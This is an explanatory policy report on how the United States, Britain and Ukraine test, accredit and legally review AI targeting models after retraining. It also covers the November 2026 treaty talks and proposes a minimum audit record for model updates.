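The directive's testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too. After a weapon's first operational tests, any changes must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible. The directive doesn't define a critical safety feature. A control that stops an attack is obviously one, but the ability to tell an ambulance from an army truck may count only if testers read the phrase broadly. Other parts of the directive support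 the broad reading, since they require monitoring to give confidence that a changed system will still avoid unintended engagements.

The directive also requires pre-fielding tests to show that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon whose model took a year to update could fail this requirement.

The armed services must obtain legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so a waiver would not by itself remove the duty to test.

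These rules may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. In a letter that month to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it shortened testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

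### A smaller test office and a 30-day deadline

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic tests, including tests of changes to weapons already in service. The director's office is separate from the services that buy the weapons, so it is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent checker. In December 2024, it published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

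In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said an internal review had found redundant work there. No public evidence shows that a faulty targeting model passed testing because of the cut. But frequent updates create more versions to test, and the office now has fewer people to set the standards and examine the results.

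According to a summary published by the Royal Australian Air Force, experts discussing the American campaign against Iran warned that the Pentagon lacked the staff, test facilities and procedures to independently verify fast-changing AI.

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to be able to deploy AI companies' latest models within 30 days of their public release. The deadline mainly concerns commercial models, such as the language models in Maven, rather than detectors that the military retrains on its own imagery. But a new commercial model, like a retrained detector, may handle some tasks worse than the version it replaces. Security approval, installation and any tests must all fit within the 30 days, so testers who find a fault in the fourth week have almost no time left to investigate it.

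The same strategy required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A model may not be accurate enough for a lawful use, so the policy makes the Pentagon's own tests more important.

Outsiders see little of this work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that no weapon "is known to have gone through the senior level review process". When asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through it, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The reviews may have happened in secret, or every weapon may have qualified for an exemption.

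### What the geospatial agency accredits

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which probably still produces Maven's detectors, has its own scheme for checking models. Its *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness" of a program's development and test procedures.

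This approach suits a model that changes often. If assessors are satisfied that a team keeps its test images separate, labels them carefully and compares each version with the last, they don't need to repeat the whole assessment after each update. But a good procedure can still produce a bad version, for instance when the test images have the same gaps as the training images. The announcement doesn't specify whether retraining triggers another accreditation.

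NGA also assesses models that it helps to build. The assessors may work separately from the developers, but they are part of the same agency. NGA has not published the accreditation results for Maven's detectors.

### What Britain requires after retraining

Britain's rules address retraining more directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers object detection in surveillance systems and AI that supports decisions, such as software that develops courses of action. The policy therefore applies to a target detector even if nobody calls the detector a weapon.

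When new training data changes a model, the project team must test both existing and new behaviours to show that the update worked and did not cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one.

In a hypothetical example of why both tests matter, developers retrain a detector because it misses tanks under camouflage netting, then run the old and new versions on the same test images.

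| Object | Images | Old version marks as a target | New version marks as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the open | 600 | 480 | 474 |
| Tanks under netting | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Ambulances | 100 | 3 | 12 |

The new version finds twice as many netted tanks, and its recall for all tanks rises from 73 to 76 percent. But it also mistakes four times as many ambulances for targets. A team that tested only the detection of netted tanks would approve the update without noticing the additional ambulance errors.

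JSP 936 also requires three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when it is good enough. A separate team uses the third to verify it. Where possible, that team should collect its data separately from the training data, because a random split of one brigade's footage would put the same fields, cameras and weather in all three sets.

Before a model is reused or retrained, the official responsible for the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Users must help test the model after it is retrained. Once it is in use, the ministry must monitor its performance and check whether conditions still match those of the tests.

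One provision lets project teams argue that an AI system is acceptable because it is no riskier than the human work it replaces. Under that standard, a retrained detector could be accepted even if it were worse than its predecessor. The separate duty to test existing behaviours would expose that decline.

How consistently teams follow the rules is less certain. The policy's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates safety in British military flying, warns that differences between AI and ordinary software can create risks that are hard to quantify. It sees no general solution except designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's errors.

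UK Defence Journal reports that each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. An AI ethics panel that includes outside experts has also advised on principles and policies since 2021, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers belong to the organisations they oversee, and advice on policy is different from checking a particular version of a detector. Test results for retrained targeting models are not public.

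These officers will find it harder to check models that British companies train on Ukraine's Avengers Labs. JSP 936 requires suppliers to document the source of all training and test data, but foreign partners cannot download Ukraine's images. If the British military buys one of these models, it will have to rely partly on Ukrainian records or collect its own footage to verify the model.

### Ukraine checks the companies

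The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists four conditions for Ukrainian companies that want to use Avengers Labs. Their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and they must not own businesses there, be under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. These conditions cover who may see and use the data, but not how accurate the resulting model is or how often it mistakes civilians for soldiers.

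For the full criteria and terms of participation, the ministry refers applicants to Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of March 2026, which could contain technical requirements that the announcement leaves out. The announcement doesn't establish whether anyone tests a company's model for performance or risk of civilian harm before it reaches a drone.

Brave1 Dataroom, the platform for training interceptor drones, lets companies "train and validate their algorithms" on military data (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). "Validate" could mean anything from a quick look at the scores to a demanding test. If the company chooses the test images and interprets the results, it is checking its own work.

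Ukraine may check models at another point, such as when the military approves a drone for service. The US Army lawyers who wrote for the Lieber Institute note that weapons issued to units need a legal review, and argue that buying through the official Brave1 market encourages proper procurement. But a company can change the model on an approved drone after the sale, and there is no public account of what check, if any, follows such an update.

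### A secure model can still be wrong

A security audit checks whether unauthorised people can read the data, alter the software or take control of the system. A model audit checks which objects the model recognises, which ones it confuses and under what conditions it fails. Ukraine's four conditions cover security, so a company could meet all of them and still produce a detector that mistakes tractors for tanks.

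Security audits and model audits overlap when an enemy tampers with the training data. If someone inserts pictures of Russian trucks labelled as ambulances, a security audit might reveal the break-in and a model audit might reveal that the detector now ignores those trucks, but either audit alone could miss the problem.

Kapusta and colleagues describe how a robot could pass two separate reviews and still be dangerous. Security testers may look for familiar software vulnerabilities without trying altered images that fool the model. A safety board may confirm that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable without considering what happens when such an image reaches the camera.

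A model audit would not have corrected the outdated entry for the school in Minab, because the entry was in a target database, not in the model.

### Does retraining make a new weapon?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal check is called a weapons review. Britain and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although American policy separately requires legal reviews. States do not have to publish the results, and no international body approves them.

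The article doesn't define "new", and lawyers wrote it in the 1970s with physical weapons in mind. A rifle will normally work the same way months after its review, but retraining a drone's model may change which objects the drone attacks, even if its engine and warhead stay the same.

The argument for reviewing a weapon again after its model is retrained is that retraining can change how the weapon behaves. Reviewers need to know whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military targets, which depends partly on the model. If an update makes a drone confuse ambulances with trucks, the evidence behind the first review no longer applies to the weapon in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews supports this view to some extent, since the weapons it lists for review include those that a state modifies after an earlier review.

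The case against a full legal review of every update is that many updates preserve the function lawyers already approved. A detector that learns to recognise a new decoy still detects military vehicles, and the update may make the drone more discriminating. A full review each time would also delay improvements that protect civilians. Lawyers could instead approve a range of acceptable behaviour at the start, and engineers could test whether each version stays within it.

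The second position works only if the original approval is specific. Approval for "a drone that detects vehicles" would cover almost any update. Engineers could test a retrained model against an approval that required, for example, that the drone detect tanks and artillery from a certain height in daylight and mark no more than a stated share of ambulances as targets.

### Is target-finding software a weapon?

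Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify because it does not fire anything and a person can reject its advice. If any information that influences an attack counted as a weapon, armies would have to review maps, radios and weather forecasts.

Unlike a map, a ranking system scores people and can determine which few names among thousands an officer considers. Article 36 also covers "methods" of warfare, meaning ways of fighting. An army that attacks people because a model gives them high scores may be using a new method even if its bombs are old. CSIS goes further and argues for treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

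Armies can test targeting software without first deciding whether it is legally a weapon. Britain's policy covers decision-support software without classifying it as one. The classification matters more under the American directive, because its testing rules apply only to systems that meet its definition of a weapon, although other Pentagon rules may still cover the rest.

### How much change should trigger a full review?

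Requiring a full review only after a significant change lets lawyers and senior officials spend their limited time on the updates that most need it. An update that teaches a detector to recognize one new truck deserves less of that time than one that lets a drone attack people for the first time. If both needed the same review, officials would either delay urgent updates or approve everything quickly. Automated tests could check every version, and people could review the large changes.

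It is hard to measure how much retraining has changed a model. Counting altered weights doesn't help, because retraining usually changes most of them slightly. Comparing the model's behaviour on a fixed test set before and after retraining is better, but weekly updates complicate the comparison.

Small losses can add up without triggering a full review if testers compare each version only with the previous week's. Suppose a full review is required when recall for any type of target drops by more than two percentage points, and recall for artillery drops by one point a week. After ten weeks, artillery recall will have fallen ten points without a review. If testers instead compare each version with the last fully reviewed one, they will order a review in the third week.

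Chance can also trigger needless reviews. Suppose testers track performance on 20 types of object, and each week performance on each type has a 5 percent chance of appearing to decline when nothing has changed. If the errors are independent, testers will get at least one false warning in 64 percent of weeks. Larger test sets reduce the problem but require more labeling.

A fixed test can also miss a change in how people use the model. Lowering a threshold, as Israeli officers described with Lavender, can add thousands of people to a list without any retraining.

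A workable rule could require a full review whenever there is a new type of target, a new region, sensor or alert threshold, or a new source of labels. An army that began using strike results as labels would then have to examine that decision even if the first test scores looked good. The rule could also require a review every few months, which could catch gradual changes that the other triggers missed.

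### What did the November 2026 treaty talks decide?

International talks have not produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

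States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva accepted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). More than 100 states had wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents could block the push.

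The Guardian report emphasises Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute the outcome to both the United States and Russia.

Even a binding treaty might not have covered most of the models that armies are known to retrain, because the talks concerned autonomous weapons. A detector whose alerts an operator confirms might not count as one.

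### What do American and European laws add?

In the United States, the defence acts for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports give some outsiders a view of the system but are not a test of each retrained model. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel has approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

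The European Union's AI Act requires documentation, testing and human oversight for many high-risk civilian systems, but Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". If a company retrains a civilian detector solely for an army, the act therefore doesn't apply to the retrained version.

If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the act can still apply to the police version despite the exemption. The company may then have test records that the army could request, though records from city streets would not show how the model performs on a battlefield.

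### What a minimum audit record would hold

An auditor needs enough information to work out what changed and to compare the new model with the old one. Five items would provide most of that information. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Data sources | 12,000 frames from two brigades, 3 to 28 May; one third from verified strikes |
| Label rules | two people label each frame without seeing the model's answer; wrecks have their own label; hits are not target labels |
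| Model version | detector 6.2, retrained from 6.1; alert threshold 60 percent |
| Fixed-test results | scores for each type of object, compared with the last fully reviewed version |
| Way back | version 6.1, stored with its software and settings; last trial on current drones on 1 June |

An auditor who knows where the training data came from can see what it may be missing. If all the frames came from two brigades, for example, the auditor can ask for a test on another part of the front. The labeling rules are just as important, because without them the auditor can't tell whether the model learned to predict what an object is, what operators accept or what drones hit.

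The version entry lets investigators connect a model to a particular strike. It must also include the alert threshold. The test results should show how the model performs on civilian objects and in difficult conditions, along with an overall score.

Returning to the previous model takes preparation. An old detector may not run on a drone with a new camera or operating system, so engineers should practise the switch. Someone also needs the authority to order the switch, based on conditions the force has set in advance.

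Restoring the old version doesn't remove the new version's effects on the data. If version 6.2 spent two weeks marking ambulances as trucks, operators may have confirmed some of those alerts and made them training labels. The record should let developers find every label created with help from 6.2, so they can recheck them before training 6.3.

Much of this is already in published guidance. JSP 936 requires records of where data came from, as well as version control for data and models. Kapusta and colleagues propose an "assurance case", a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. They want confidence in the system to depend on continued checks. Their framework is a proposal, so it doesn't show what the Pentagon does for each update.

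### Would these checks make retraining too slow?

Armies have a strong argument against slow checks. If the enemy introduces a new attack drone that the old model can't detect, each day of testing the update may lead to more deaths. The old model also makes errors, so refusing an update isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

Much of the testing can be fast, however. A computer that processes 50 images a second can run a test of 20,000 images in under seven minutes. Labelling new test images takes longer. At two minutes each, 1,000 images would take about 33 hours, which ten people could finish in an afternoon. An extra day of testing would modestly lengthen a week-long cycle like Zvook's, but would double a one-day cycle like Maven's in 2018.

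In urgent cases, an army could run the new model beside the old one and let operators see both sets of alerts. It could also give the update to a few units first, or allow the new version to suggest targets but not select them without a person. A full review could follow within a fixed number of days, and the army would return to the old model if the update failed.

Secrecy makes outside checks harder. If a public table showed that a detector finds only 30 percent of tanks under netting, the enemy would know to use netting. Even a list of data sources could reveal where drones fly and which enemy equipment they have seen.

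Detailed test results could reveal a model's weak points, which is a good reason to keep them secret from the public, but not from every outsider. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the results on military premises and report to a parliamentary committee. The government could publish how many updates it fielded, how many had an independent test and how often it returned to an earlier version. Those totals would reveal little about a model's weaknesses, though they would not let the public judge whether the tests were any good.

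An army could also give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record on the day it fields an update. The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the record, and changing even one word produces a different code. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents. After a wrong strike, investigators could recalculate it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the record since the update.
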